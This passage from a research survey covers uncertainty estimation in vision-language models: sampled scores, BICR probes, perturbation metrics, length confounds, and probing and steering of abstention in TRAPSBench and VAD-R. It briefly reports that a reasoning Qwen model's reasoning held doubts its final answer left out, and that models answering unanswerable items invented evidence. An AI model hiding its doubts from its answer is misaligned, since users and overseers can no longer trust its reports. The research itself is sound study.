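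P(True) tends to rate doubtful items as more certain than clean ones, but this may not be a failure. If Gemma 4 12B replies to a blurred label with "I can't read the text", that reply is true, and a model that judges its own answer should rate it as true. Gemma refused to answer 71% of the image items and 3% of the clean ones. When the prompt also asked for a short phrase, refusals became rarer and P(True)'s AUROC for image items rose from 0.29 to 0.79. This explanation doesn't apply to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose self-check prompt contained the question but not the answer.

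The last four rows of the table come from a separate run with longer answers, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. For example, sequence probability on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.84 on image items in the main run and 0.78 in the separate one. Within the separate run, VL-Uncertainty, which blurs the photograph and rephrases the question, mostly did worse than semantic entropy computed from the same number of samples with the input unchanged. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, it scored 0.08 lower for both image and text items. If extra blur failed mainly because the photographs were already blurred, as the arithmetic of repeated blurring suggests, the gap should have been larger for image items.

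Every comparison sets one source against clean items, so the AUROCs of 0.85 for images and 0.89 for questions measure only how well semantic entropy separates each kind of bad item from clean ones. Wang and colleagues did not test whether it can tell a bad photograph from a bad question.

### BICR: a probe trained with a black image

BICR, short for Blind-Image Contrastive Ranking, has the widest gap between sources in the table. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, developed it to catch answers that come from the language prior, such as "5 ml" for a label the model has not used. An ordinary probe trained on hidden states from real photographs has no examples of what the state looks like when the image contributes nothing. BICR supplies them:

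1. The VLM processes the photograph and the question, and a program saves the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins.
2. The VLM processes the same question with a black image of the same size, and the program saves that state too.
3. A small network turns each state into a confidence, $\hat p^{\text{real}}$ and $\hat p^{\text{black}}$.
4. Training adjusts the network so that $\hat p^{\text{real}}$ predicts whether the VLM's answer is correct, and so that it exceeds $\hat p^{\text{black}}$ when the answer is correct.

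The second requirement is a ranking loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i \max\!\big(0,\; \gamma - (\hat p_i^{\text{real}} - \hat p_i^{\text{black}})\big)}{\sum_i y_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap that escapes a penalty. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the VLM reads the dose correctly. If the probe gives 0.80 with the photograph and 0.75 with the black image, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.15. If it gives 0.80 and 0.40, there is no penalty. Wrong answers don't enter this term, because an answer can be wrong whether or not it relied on the image. The full loss adds a standard classification loss and the Brier score. In use, the probe needs only the state from the real photograph, so the black image adds no cost.

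Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained probes for five VLMs on 20,000 questions from GQA, a set of short questions about everyday photographs, and tested them on 30,514 questions, more than half of them from other datasets. The probes predicted whether answers were correct with an average AUROC of 0.786. This fell to 0.753 without the ranking loss, while a separately tuned probe with only the classification loss reached 0.766. The black image therefore adds about 0.02 to 0.03 to the AUROC, depending on the comparison.

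Each VLM needs its own probe. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on only 430 questions from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders, and applied them unchanged to VizWiz. The Qwen2.5-VL-7B probe still separated bad photographs and bad questions from clean items with an impressive score of about 0.90. On cross-modal items it was close to guessing, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.61.

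There are several possible reasons. The probe was trained on CLEVR questions whose answers could be checked against the scene, so it learned from errors of perception, and its training data probably included few or no ambiguous questions. The contrast with a black image doesn't help either, because a sharp photograph of two medicine bottles is as far from a black image as a sharp photograph of one. Finally, BICR predicts whether an answer is correct, and a model asked for "the dose" can give a correct answer for one of the two bottles.

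None of these reasons explains why the same recipe reached 0.80 on the same items with Gemma 4 12B. The ranking loss can't be the cause, since the cross-modal AUROC without it was 0.51 for Qwen and 0.80 for Gemma. The difference probably comes from the two models' hidden states, or from which of their features happened to correlate with errors on 430 synthetic scenes. Results from the third model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, support the second possibility, because its probe was near chance for all three groups. A direct test would be to add ambiguous questions to the training set and check whether the Qwen probe improves.

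### Do scores rise when an input gets worse?

The comparison of VizWiz groups can't rule out that cross-modal items differ from clean ones in their subjects as well as in their ambiguity. The second part of the benchmark avoids this with clean-perturbed pairs. Wang and colleagues applied fifteen types of edit to clean items from VizWiz, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR:

- seven to the image: blur, two kinds of noise, pixelation, changed brightness, inverted brightness values, and scattered black pixels;
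- five to the question: typos, dropped words, shuffled phrases, and rewrites by GPT-4o that make the question invalid or ask for an opinion;
- three to the fit between them: a rewrite by GPT-4o that makes the question ambiguous, another that asks about something out of view, and a mask over the region that the question is about.

The Uncertainty Reflection Rate (URR) is the share of pairs in which the score goes up:

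$$URR = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : u(T(x_i; s)) > u(x_i)\,\}.$$

In the invented example below, a model gives ten sampled answers before and after blur, and $u$ is the semantic entropy of their groups.

| Item | Groups before | Groups after | $u$ before | $u$ after | $\Delta u$ | Right before, wrong after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 9, 1 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.90 | +0.57 | Yes |
| Menu | 7, 3 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 | +0.19 | No |
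| Cat | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Tin | 5, 5 | 8, 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.19 | No |

The score rises for the bottle and the menu, so the URR is 2/4, or 0.50. The tie for the cat counts as no rise. Because of such ties, the rate without any edit was only 0.45 to 0.48 for the four models with full results. The URR also doesn't measure the size of a rise, so a rise of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.57.

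The published rates average three of the sampled scores (lexical similarity, DegMat and LUQ). The table shows a selection.

| Edit | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite that asks for an opinion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Blur | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Mask over the relevant region | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
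| Typos | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous rewrite | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Wang and colleagues found that the rate was clearly above sampling noise in 117 of 168 settings with image edits (70%), 61 of 120 with question edits (51%) and 16 of 40 with cross-modal edits (40%). Each setting is a combination of model, edit and dataset.

The low cross-modal count comes mostly from the rewritten questions. In the detailed results, the mask passed in 12 of 24 settings, while the two types of rewrite passed in 4 of 16, including 1 of 8 for ambiguous questions. No person checked whether GPT-4o's rewrites were ambiguous or unanswerable, so the scores may have stayed flat because the rewrites added little uncertainty.

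A stricter experiment on CLEVR supports this reading. The program that generates CLEVR scenes records every object, so Wang and colleagues could be certain that an edited question was ambiguous. In a scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, they changed "What shape is the yellow metal object?" to "What shape is the metal object?" On Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of pairs in which the score rose was 28 percentage points higher after this kind of edit than after an edit that kept the answer unique. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was 22 points, but on the 50 pairs in which no answer was cut off, it was 8.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

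Part of the rise came from good answers that listed several objects. On questions about an attribute such as shape, 79% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's samples mentioned several matching objects, compared with 3% for the original questions. A list is often the best reply to an ambiguous question, but a score based on agreement can count differently worded lists as disagreement.

The scores don't rise with every edit. Wang and colleagues also tested mild image compression, a 2.5% crop from each side, a 10% brightness change, altered punctuation and paraphrased questions. These edits left the rate within 0.02 of sampling noise, while the harmful edits raised it by 0.11 to 0.20 on the same items.

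### Rising scores and new errors

A score that rises after blur is more useful if it rises most on the questions that blur causes the model to get wrong. The Hallucination Consistency Coefficient (HCC) measures this. It is the correlation between the change in the score and an indicator that is 1 when the model was right on the clean item and wrong on the perturbed one:

$$HCC = \sqrt{q\,(1-q)}\;\cdot\;\frac{m_1 - m_0}{s_\Delta}.$$

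Here $q$ is the share of pairs with a new error, $m_1$ is the average change in the score for those pairs, $m_0$ is the average for the other pairs, and $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of all the changes. In the example, the bottle and the cat have new errors. Their scores change by 0.285 on average, the other two by 0, and the standard deviation is 0.281. The HCC is therefore (0.285 / 0.281) × 0.5, or about 0.51.

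Ten samples of "cat" before the blur and ten of "dog" after it both have zero entropy, which keeps the coefficient low. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their score, which combines the variety of sampled answers with their probabilities, also misses repeated errors.

Wang and colleagues used CLEVR because they could work out the right answers from its scene records. They checked 600 questions, dropped 138 with wrong or disputable labels, and excluded pairs in which the model declined to answer the perturbed version. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, blur changed the answer from right to wrong for 49% of the counting questions, and black and white specks did so for 41% of the questions about an object's attributes. Inverting the brightness values did so for 56% of the attribute questions, but this also changes the picture's colours, so some of these "errors" may correctly describe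 the edited picture.

The link between score changes and new errors was weak. The HCC was significantly positive in 693 of 1,902 settings (36%) and significantly negative in 115. Among questions the model had first answered correctly, Wang and colleagues found that the change in score ranked new errors above answers that stayed correct with a median AUROC of 0.60.

The perturbed item's score alone did better than the change in score from the clean version, reaching 0.69. A question already close to failing may go wrong after only a small rise in its score. Suppose one question goes from 0.80 to 0.90 and becomes wrong, while another goes from 0 to 0.50 and stays right. The change wrongly ranks the second as more doubtful, whereas the final score ranks the first higher. Subtracting two sampled scores also adds their noise together. Because an app has no clean version to subtract, 0.69 is closer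 to what an app could achieve, though still modest.

The data behind both medians are uneven. In 597 of the settings, fewer than ten answers went from right to wrong. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80% of the new errors were answers cut off by an output limit, and excluding them lowered its median AUROC for the change from 0.66 to 0.50.

Scores also differ in whether they use the image after the model has answered. Lau and colleagues held a model's answers fixed, blacked out or removed the image, and recomputed several scores. Semantic entropy and their own score became worse at identifying errors. Eigenscore hardly changed. It measures only how widely the answers are spread in the model's embedding space, so the image can affect it only by changing the answers.

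### Counting words as a rival score

A model might answer a question about a sharp label with "10 ml" and one about a blurred label with "I'm sorry, but the image is too blurry for me to read the label". Counting the words in each answer would be enough to distinguish the two photographs. Wang and colleagues tested this word count on the image and clean items. The table also shows the best of the four sampled scores after they removed the effect of answer length.

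| Model | Semantic entropy | Length alone | Best sampled score, length removed | Refusals: image items, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71%, 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 63%, 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 51%, 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (second run) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 27%, 2% |
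| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 24%, 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 19%, 0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 19%, 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8%, 1% |

Answer length alone did better than semantic entropy on three models, all of which refused often. To remove the effect of length, Wang and colleagues computed each score's AUROC in two ways and kept the lower value. The first compared doubtful items only with clean items whose answers were the same length. The second fitted the trend between length and score on clean answers and subtracted it.

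Answer length is a meaningful cue because refusals express doubt. However, an experimenter may credit semantic entropy with detecting blur when the answer already reports it. Adding a sampled score to a classifier that used only answer length raised AUROC by 0.01 on Gemma 4 12B and lowered it by 0.01 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. InternVL3.5-8B seldom refused, and on that model the scores contained information that length did not.

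For bad questions, by contrast, the best score still separated text items from clean ones after the same correction, with an AUROC of at least 0.72 on every model. For cross-modal items, the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.77.

The 20-token cap makes these results harder to interpret. It cut off between 84% and 97% of the most likely answers from five of the open models, so the answers varied little in length and their scores describe only how they begin. An answer that opens with "The image shows a white plastic bottle with a blue cap and a label on the front" may reach the cap before it gives the dose. The figure of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is also fragile, since it rose to 0.66 when Wang and colleagues corrected for the full length of the answers.

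The confound also depends on the prompt. Adding "Answer with a short phrase" to the questions cut refusals on image items from 27–71% to 11–43% across four models. On Gemma 4 12B, the best score then reached 0.88 for image items, compared with 0.82 for length alone, whereas length had done better without the instruction. But the instruction also lowered the best cross-modal AUROC by 0.06 or 0.07 on all four models, perhaps because a short phrase leaves little room to mention both bottles.

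### Short and long answers to the same questions

Seifi and colleagues compared uncertainty scores that need no training and varied the length of the answers. They tested twelve open VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using AUROC to measure how well each score separates wrong answers from right ones. They didn't sort the questions by source of uncertainty.

| Score | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | Passes through the model |
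|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 2 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 11 |

The columns use different benchmarks, so the differences between them reflect both length and the questions. MM-Vet gives a cleaner comparison because its short and detailed prompts used the same questions. Accuracy barely changed, from 55.4% to 54.6%, but maximum token entropy dropped from 0.74 to 0.57 and P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

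Token entropy probably loses its value on long answers because they contain many points where the wording could vary. Entropy can peak at the choice between "the label says" and "the label reads" rather than at the dose. P(True) has trouble with short answers instead, because a bare "10" gives a model little to judge.

Semantic entropy does not work well on multiple-choice questions. Ten samples fell into an average of only 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, so many questions had tied scores at or near zero. On open questions, the average was above five groups regardless of answer length. Kernel language entropy had an advantage on these questions because it also accounts for partial agreement between groups.

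Among the leading scores, only P(True) clearly improved with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for 26 billion or more. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) reached 0.76, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy, and required less than a fifth of the computation.

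These are respectable results for a score that ranked VizWiz's doubtful items below the clean ones. The two tests measure different things, since a high P(True) for a truthful refusal helps to predict correctness but makes the blur harder to detect.

Seifi and colleagues used their findings to design a rule that picks the uncertainty score by answer length. It uses maximum token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. The model also answers the question a second time with the option to say "unknown", and if it does, the rule marks the original answer as doubtful whatever its score. The full method takes three passes and reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy. Most of the gain came from the "unknown" option, since the rule scored 0.74 without it. Seifi and colleagues chose the rule after seeing which scores did best on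 these benchmarks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

They also asked how many questions a system could answer if at most 20% of its answers may be wrong. With a perfect score, it would answer every question that the model gets right and add wrong answers until they make up a fifth of the total. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the permitted error rate is $r$, that share is

$$\frac{a}{1 - r}.$$

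Average accuracy on short answers was 62%, so with a perfect uncertainty score the model could answer at most 0.62 / 0.8, or 78%, of the questions at 80% accuracy. With the best single score it could answer 51%. For long answers the maximum was 70%, and the best score reached 36%. Rescaling the scores can't close these gaps, because some wrong answers rank among the most confident.

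## Whether hidden states carry one signal or several

Scores based on a model's output can miss errors the model makes with full confidence. Its hidden states may contain more information. If they changed in the same way whenever evidence was missing for any reason, one probe could cover every source of uncertainty.

### Training a probe on one source and testing it on another

A transfer test checks for shared information by training a probe on one source of uncertainty and testing it, unchanged, on another. For example, the probe could be trained on pairs of photographs of the medicine bottle, one with the dose visible and one with a thumb covering it. Each test pair would use the same photograph with two questions, "What is the dose?" and "When does it expire?", the second of which is unanswerable because the date is on the back of the bottle. If the probe usually scores the unanswerable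 question higher, the covered dose and the missing date must change the hidden state in partly similar ways.

Transfer doesn't require the changes to be very similar. Let $\delta_B$ be the average shift in the hidden state from answerable to unanswerable items for source $B$, and let $w$ be a probe direction of length 1 learned from source $A$. If the states scatter around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ along $w$, the probe's AUROC on $B$ is

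$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose each source shifts the state by four standard deviations and the probe points exactly along the shift for $A$. Its AUROC on $A$ is then 0.998. If the shifts for $A$ and $B$ have a cosine of 0.25, they are about 75 degrees apart, yet the AUROC on $B$ is still 0.76. With a cosine of 0, it is 0.5.

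Successful transfer shows that two sources of uncertainty share some information that a probe can use. They may still have different causes, since the shared information could be as general as "this question doesn't suit this picture". Successful transfer also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. Testing that requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. Failed transfer is hard to interpret too, because the probe may have learned a feature specific to its training data. This may be why the BICR probe for Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed ambiguous questions.

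### Matched videos with and without the evidence

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, built a dataset well suited to transfer tests. It consists of 1,404 pairs of items about short videos of balls, ramps, dominoes and dice, which a physics simulator generates. In the control item of each pair, the video shows the outcome. The other item, called the void, is unanswerable for one of four reasons:

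| Set | Pairs | What makes the void unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 202 | A wall hides the outcome |
| Chaos | 500 | The video stops before an outcome that tiny differences in the starting position would change |
| Unobservable detail | 202 | The occlusion scene is in full view, but the question asks for something no video of it shows |
| False premise | 500 | The chaos scene is complete, but the question makes no sense, as in "What is the weight of the red color?" |

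Pramono and colleagues call the last two sets ill-posed. They tested sixteen VLMs and used three language models to judge whether each response was an answer or an abstention. A hedge followed by an answer counted as an answer.

Their score, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS), combines accuracy with selective abstention:

$$PECS = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\; \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs}).$$

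Acc is the share of control items the model answers correctly, AbsRec is the share of void items on which it abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of control items on which it abstains. Suppose a model given 100 pairs answers 70 controls correctly and abstains on 40 voids and 5 controls. Its score is 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.05), or about 0.25. A more cautious model that answers 35 controls correctly and abstains on 90 voids and 60 controls scores only 0.35 × (0.90 − 0.60), or about 0.11. A model that always abstains or always answers scores 0.

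PECS can't exceed accuracy, so a low score may reflect trouble reading the scene. On the dice videos, the models averaged 25.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 16.7%. Even with perfect abstention, their average PECS would have been only about 0.26.

The table shows averages over the four sets for seven of the models. Each arrow goes from the average with the standard prompt to the average with a guided prompt, which adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient.

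| Model | Abstained on voids | Abstained on controls | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.29 → 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.20 → 0.56 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% → 64% | 0.7% → 1.7% | 0.13 → 0.45 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 38% → 66% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 0.25 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.14 → 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.16 → 0.22 |
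| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 35% → 46% | 9.6% → 12.7% | 0.08 → 0.10 |

No model scored above 0.29 with the standard prompt, which discourages abstention by telling the model that it is part of a robot, that accuracy and efficiency are critical, and that it should give a final answer. Adding one sentence to the prompt made the large models much more selective, so they must have been able to tell most of the voids from the controls. The three small open models at the bottom of the table, which Pramono and colleagues later probed, gained much less.

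When a model did answer a void, it usually invented evidence that the video didn't show. This was true of 87% to 99% of the roughly 100 such answers checked for each of six models. For example, when asked whether a hidden object reached a wall, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the object hit the wall at 3.2 seconds and bounced back.

Reasoning before the answer helped in one model family and hurt in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the voids with reasoning and 34% without it, while the large Qwen3-VL abstained on 29% in its reasoning version and 38% in its non-reasoning version. In 24% of the sampled cases where the reasoning Qwen model answered a void, its reasoning contained doubts that the final answer left out.

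### Impossible questions stand out more than missing evidence

All sixteen models abstained more often when the question was flawed than when the video lacked the evidence. The median ratio was about four to one in the original evaluation by Pramono and colleagues, and about three to one using the updated abstention rates in the same paper.

Part of the gap arises because some faults are more obvious than others. A model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without using the video. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct abstained on 82% of false-premise questions, 45% of questions about unobservable details, 14% of those with occluded outcomes and 12% of those whose videos stopped early. By contrast, the updated rates show that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained slightly more often when a wall hid the outcome than when the question asked for an unobservable detail.

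Visible obstacles also helped models abstain. In a breakdown of the original items, models abstained on 27.0% of the voids in three types of scene with an explicit obstacle, such as a tunnel that two balls enter, and on 4.9% of those in twelve types of scene with less obvious gaps. Chaos videos that stop early have no obstacle, so no single frame looks wrong.

### Which sources share information

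Pramono and colleagues wanted to find out whether the small models register missing evidence without reporting it. They saved the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B at 37 layers for every item, trained a logistic-regression probe to distinguish voids from controls in one set, and tested it on each of the other sets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Occlusion | Chaos | Unobservable detail | False premise |
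|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | – | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chaos | 0.88 | – | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Unobservable detail | 0.84 | 0.65 | – | 0.69 |
| False premise | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.57 | – |

The diagonal is blank because a probe's success on the same set it was trained on proves little. Such probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 from the first layer on, since a wall in the image or a strange question is enough to identify the unanswerable examples.

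Transfer between a video set and a question set is the best evidence of shared information. Paired items differ only in the video in the occlusion set and only in the question in the false-premise set. Recognizing a wall or a question's wording in one set would not help a probe in the other, yet the AUROC was 0.91 in one direction and 0.86 in the other.

The two question sets share the least signal. A probe trained on false premises scored 0.57 on unobservable details, and even this figure is inflated because Pramono and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best of 37 layers for each pair of sets. On 202 pairs, the best of 37 independent random scores would average about 0.56. The best layer ranged from the 2nd to the 36th, so the table doesn't show that one probe at one layer would work for every source.

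A probe might succeed only because it detects that the model is about to abstain, so Pramono and colleagues repeated the training and testing using only the voids the model had answered, plus their controls. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the 0.91 fell to 0.87 and the 0.57 to 0.51, while averages over groups of four pairs of sets fell by no more than 0.03. The hidden states therefore separated voids from controls even where the model gave an unjustified answer.

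Gemma 4 E4B did less well on the check, with its group averages falling by 0.06 to 0.11. The score of its probe trained on chaos and tested on unobservable details dropped from 0.89 to 0.58. Much of that transfer therefore seems to have depended on items where the model abstained.

### Adding the difference to the hidden state

Steering tests whether a direction in the hidden states can change what the model does. For each set, Pramono and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the voids and of the controls at layer 20, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

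$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{void}} - \bar h_{\text{control}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{void}} - \bar h_{\text{control}} \rVert}.$$

They added $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at every token while the model processed an item from another set and generated its answer. A positive $\alpha$ should make the model abstain on a control, where the evidence is present, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it answer on a void, where the evidence is missing.

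Pramono and colleagues report that, with the guided prompt and $\alpha = 10$, directions from the occlusion family (occlusion and unobservable detail) raised abstention on controls from 11% to 75%, while directions from the chaos family (chaos and false premise) raised it only to 15%. The individual results they list average 82% and 26%, so the exact figures depend on which combinations one counts.

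The family averages also mix the effect of the direction with the effect of the scenes it was tested on. Most tests of occlusion-family directions used chaos scenes, and most tests of chaos-family directions used occlusion scenes. Sorting the results by scene separates the two effects:

| Direction taken from | Abstained on chaos controls | Abstained on occlusion controls |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18% | 0% |
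| Occlusion | 90% | 46%* |
| Unobservable detail | 100% | 48% |
| Chaos | 70%* | 2% |
| False premise | 96% | 4% |

The starred results come from tests on the direction's own set, in which a keyword search replaced the three judges. Each cell covers 50 items.

Every direction worked on chaos scenes, including the one from false-premise questions. The families differed only on occlusion scenes, where occlusion-family directions made the model abstain on almost half the controls and chaos-family directions on almost none. The chaos family does fail there, but its failure is narrower than the contrast between 75% and 15% suggests.

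Pramono and colleagues explain the difference using the cosines between the directions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to 0. The directions for occlusion, unobservable detail and false premise had cosines of 0.19 to 0.25 with one another, while the chaos direction had cosines between −0.05 and 0.08 with those three. On this reading, an occluding wall and a question with a false premise both change a part of the hidden state that represents missing evidence in general, and a video that stops early changes something else.

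The cosine between the occlusion and chaos directions is −0.05, so videos that stop early hardly move the hidden state along the occlusion direction at that layer. Yet adding the occlusion direction to chaos controls made the model abstain on 90% of them. Steering therefore shows that pushing the state in this direction leads to "I don't know", but not that missing evidence in the chaos videos normally causes abstention through the same direction.

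Pramono and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might also represent hedging or refusal in general. They point out that subtracting the occlusion direction cut the model's abstention on chaos voids from 76% to 0%, which links the direction to abstention that occurs without steering. But subtracting a large vector can also push the hidden state beyond its normal range, so this evidence is suggestive at best. They leave the more direct test, copying hidden states between the two items of a pair, for later work.

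Steering had little effect unless the prompt allowed Qwen3-VL-8B to say "I don't know". With the standard prompt, the same directions raised abstention on controls from 0% to only 1%. Directions computed with and without permission to abstain had cosines of 0.94 to 0.97, so the hidden states contained much the same distinction under both prompts.

### Three models with different internal patterns

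Pramono and colleagues repeated the experiments on Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. In all three models, transfer was above chance for most pairs of sets, and adding a vector at one layer changed how often the model abstained. The details differed:

| Result | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest transfer | 0.57, false premise to unobservable detail | 0.66, unobservable detail to occlusion | 0.52, chaos to unobservable detail |
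| Cosine of occlusion and unobservable detail | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Steering towards abstention, standard prompt | 0% → 1% | 3% → 17% | 13% → 50% |
| Steering towards abstention, guided prompt | 11% → 54% | 25% → 39% | 16% → 50% |
| Occlusion-family directions | 11% → 75% | 35% → 84% | 19% → 54% |
| Chaos-family directions | 11% → 15% | 15% → 29% | 13% → 47% |

The two question sets, which share the least in Qwen3-VL-8B, transfer well to each other in Gemma (0.96 and 0.90) and LLaVA (0.87 and 0.83). In Gemma, their directions have a cosine of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for occlusion and chaos. So which sources share information depends on the model.

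The last two rows are also less comparable than they look. The Gemma and LLaVA figures come from testing each direction on its own type of scene, so they measure how strongly it works there but don't measure how well it transfers to other types of scene.

### Probes for misread text

Earlier work on misread text had suggested that probes generalise more widely. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B to predict when the model had misread text in an image or video, such as reading "50 mph" as "60 mph". They call the method Latent Representation Probing.

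One study compared three designs. The first joins the hidden states of all layers and trains a single network on them. The second uses the attention that each part of the model gives to the visual tokens. The third trains a separate probe for each layer, keeps the five that do best on validation data and takes a majority vote. The vote worked best overall, with average abstention accuracy 7.6% above that of the best alternative method. Abstention accuracy is the share of items on which the system either abstains from a wrong answer or gives a right one. The most useful layers were in the middle of the network.

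Yao and colleagues also tested the probes on four synthetic datasets that simulate different reasons for low confidence, and report an average abstention accuracy of 0.825. They take this as evidence that the probes learned a general representation of uncertainty. An AUROC for each source would be stronger evidence, because an average can hide one source on which the probes fail, as it would for the probes in TRAPSBench. Abstention accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, a system that always abstains scores 0.80 on a set where the model misreads 80% of the texts.

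When Yao and colleagues moved probes between datasets, those based on attention did better than those based on hidden states, with a gain of 5.8% over the best trained alternative. A different design had done best when probes were tested on the dataset they were trained on. Hidden states contain more detail, which may give a probe more opportunities to learn patterns that hold only for its training set.

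The shape of the attention alone seems to be of little use for predicting whether an answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, measured how many clusters the attention formed on the image and how widely it spread. Neither correlated with whether the answer was right (0.001 and −0.012), whereas probes on hidden states reached AUROCs above 0.95 in the best cases. This is compatible with the results of Yao and colleagues, because their probes learned which attention heads matter, while the measures of Mann and colleagues describe only how focused the attention is. Mann and colleagues also found that LLaVA-1.5 depended on a fragile late stage of processing, while PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL spread the information more widely and withstood large changes to their hidden states.

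### From simulated scenes to photographs

The TRAPSBench sets all come from one simulator, so they share a style of image and question. He and Chen's VAD-R benchmark is more varied. It uses unedited photographs and has 300 test questions, half of them unanswerable, mostly because the relevant object is too small or out of sight.

When asked these questions directly, eight open VLMs abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and none of the answerable ones. When asked whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the same models answered no for 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and 23% of the answerable ones, so the prompt made them more cautious as well as more selective. In three commercial models, the same change of prompt raised the rate of abstaining or answering no from 16.3% to 94.9% on unanswerable questions and from 2% to 32% on answerable ones.

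Switching between the two prompts shifted the hidden states substantially, but much the same direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions under both. He and Chen computed an answerability direction for each prompt from the difference between average states, much as in TRAPSBench. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the direction from the prompt that asks for a judgement separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94 even when the model was only answering, compared with 0.95 for the direction from the answering prompt.

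These figures may be high partly because of how He and Chen chose the questions. A newer Qwen model checked each candidate unanswerable question, and only 926 of 4,066 passed. The check probably favours questions that a Qwen model can recognise as unanswerable. A person reviewed 100 of the test items and confirmed 93 of the labels.

Transfer to other benchmarks was poor. One method in the comparison trains a classifier on the model's scores for every possible first token of its answer. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, its AUROC was 0.91 on VAD-R, but 0.57 on TUBench and 0.56 on UNK-VQA. He and Chen's own method trains the model to write a letter for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before its answer, and a classifier on late hidden states helps choose the letter. This raised the share of correct decisions on VAD-R from 57% to 86%, but the method's AUROC also fell, from 0.93 on VAD-R to 0.57 and 0.58 on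 the other two benchmarks.

### What a question gives away by itself

One reason for poor transfer is that "unanswerable" leaves different traces in different benchmarks. He and Chen's classifiers that used only the question or only the image, described earlier, show how large these traces are. They reached these AUROCs:

| Questions | Question only | Image only |
|---|---|---|
| TUBench, ordinary photographs | 0.85 | 0.50 |
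| TUBench, geometry | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| TUBench, tables with blank cells | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MM-UPD, right option missing | 1.00 | 0.50 |
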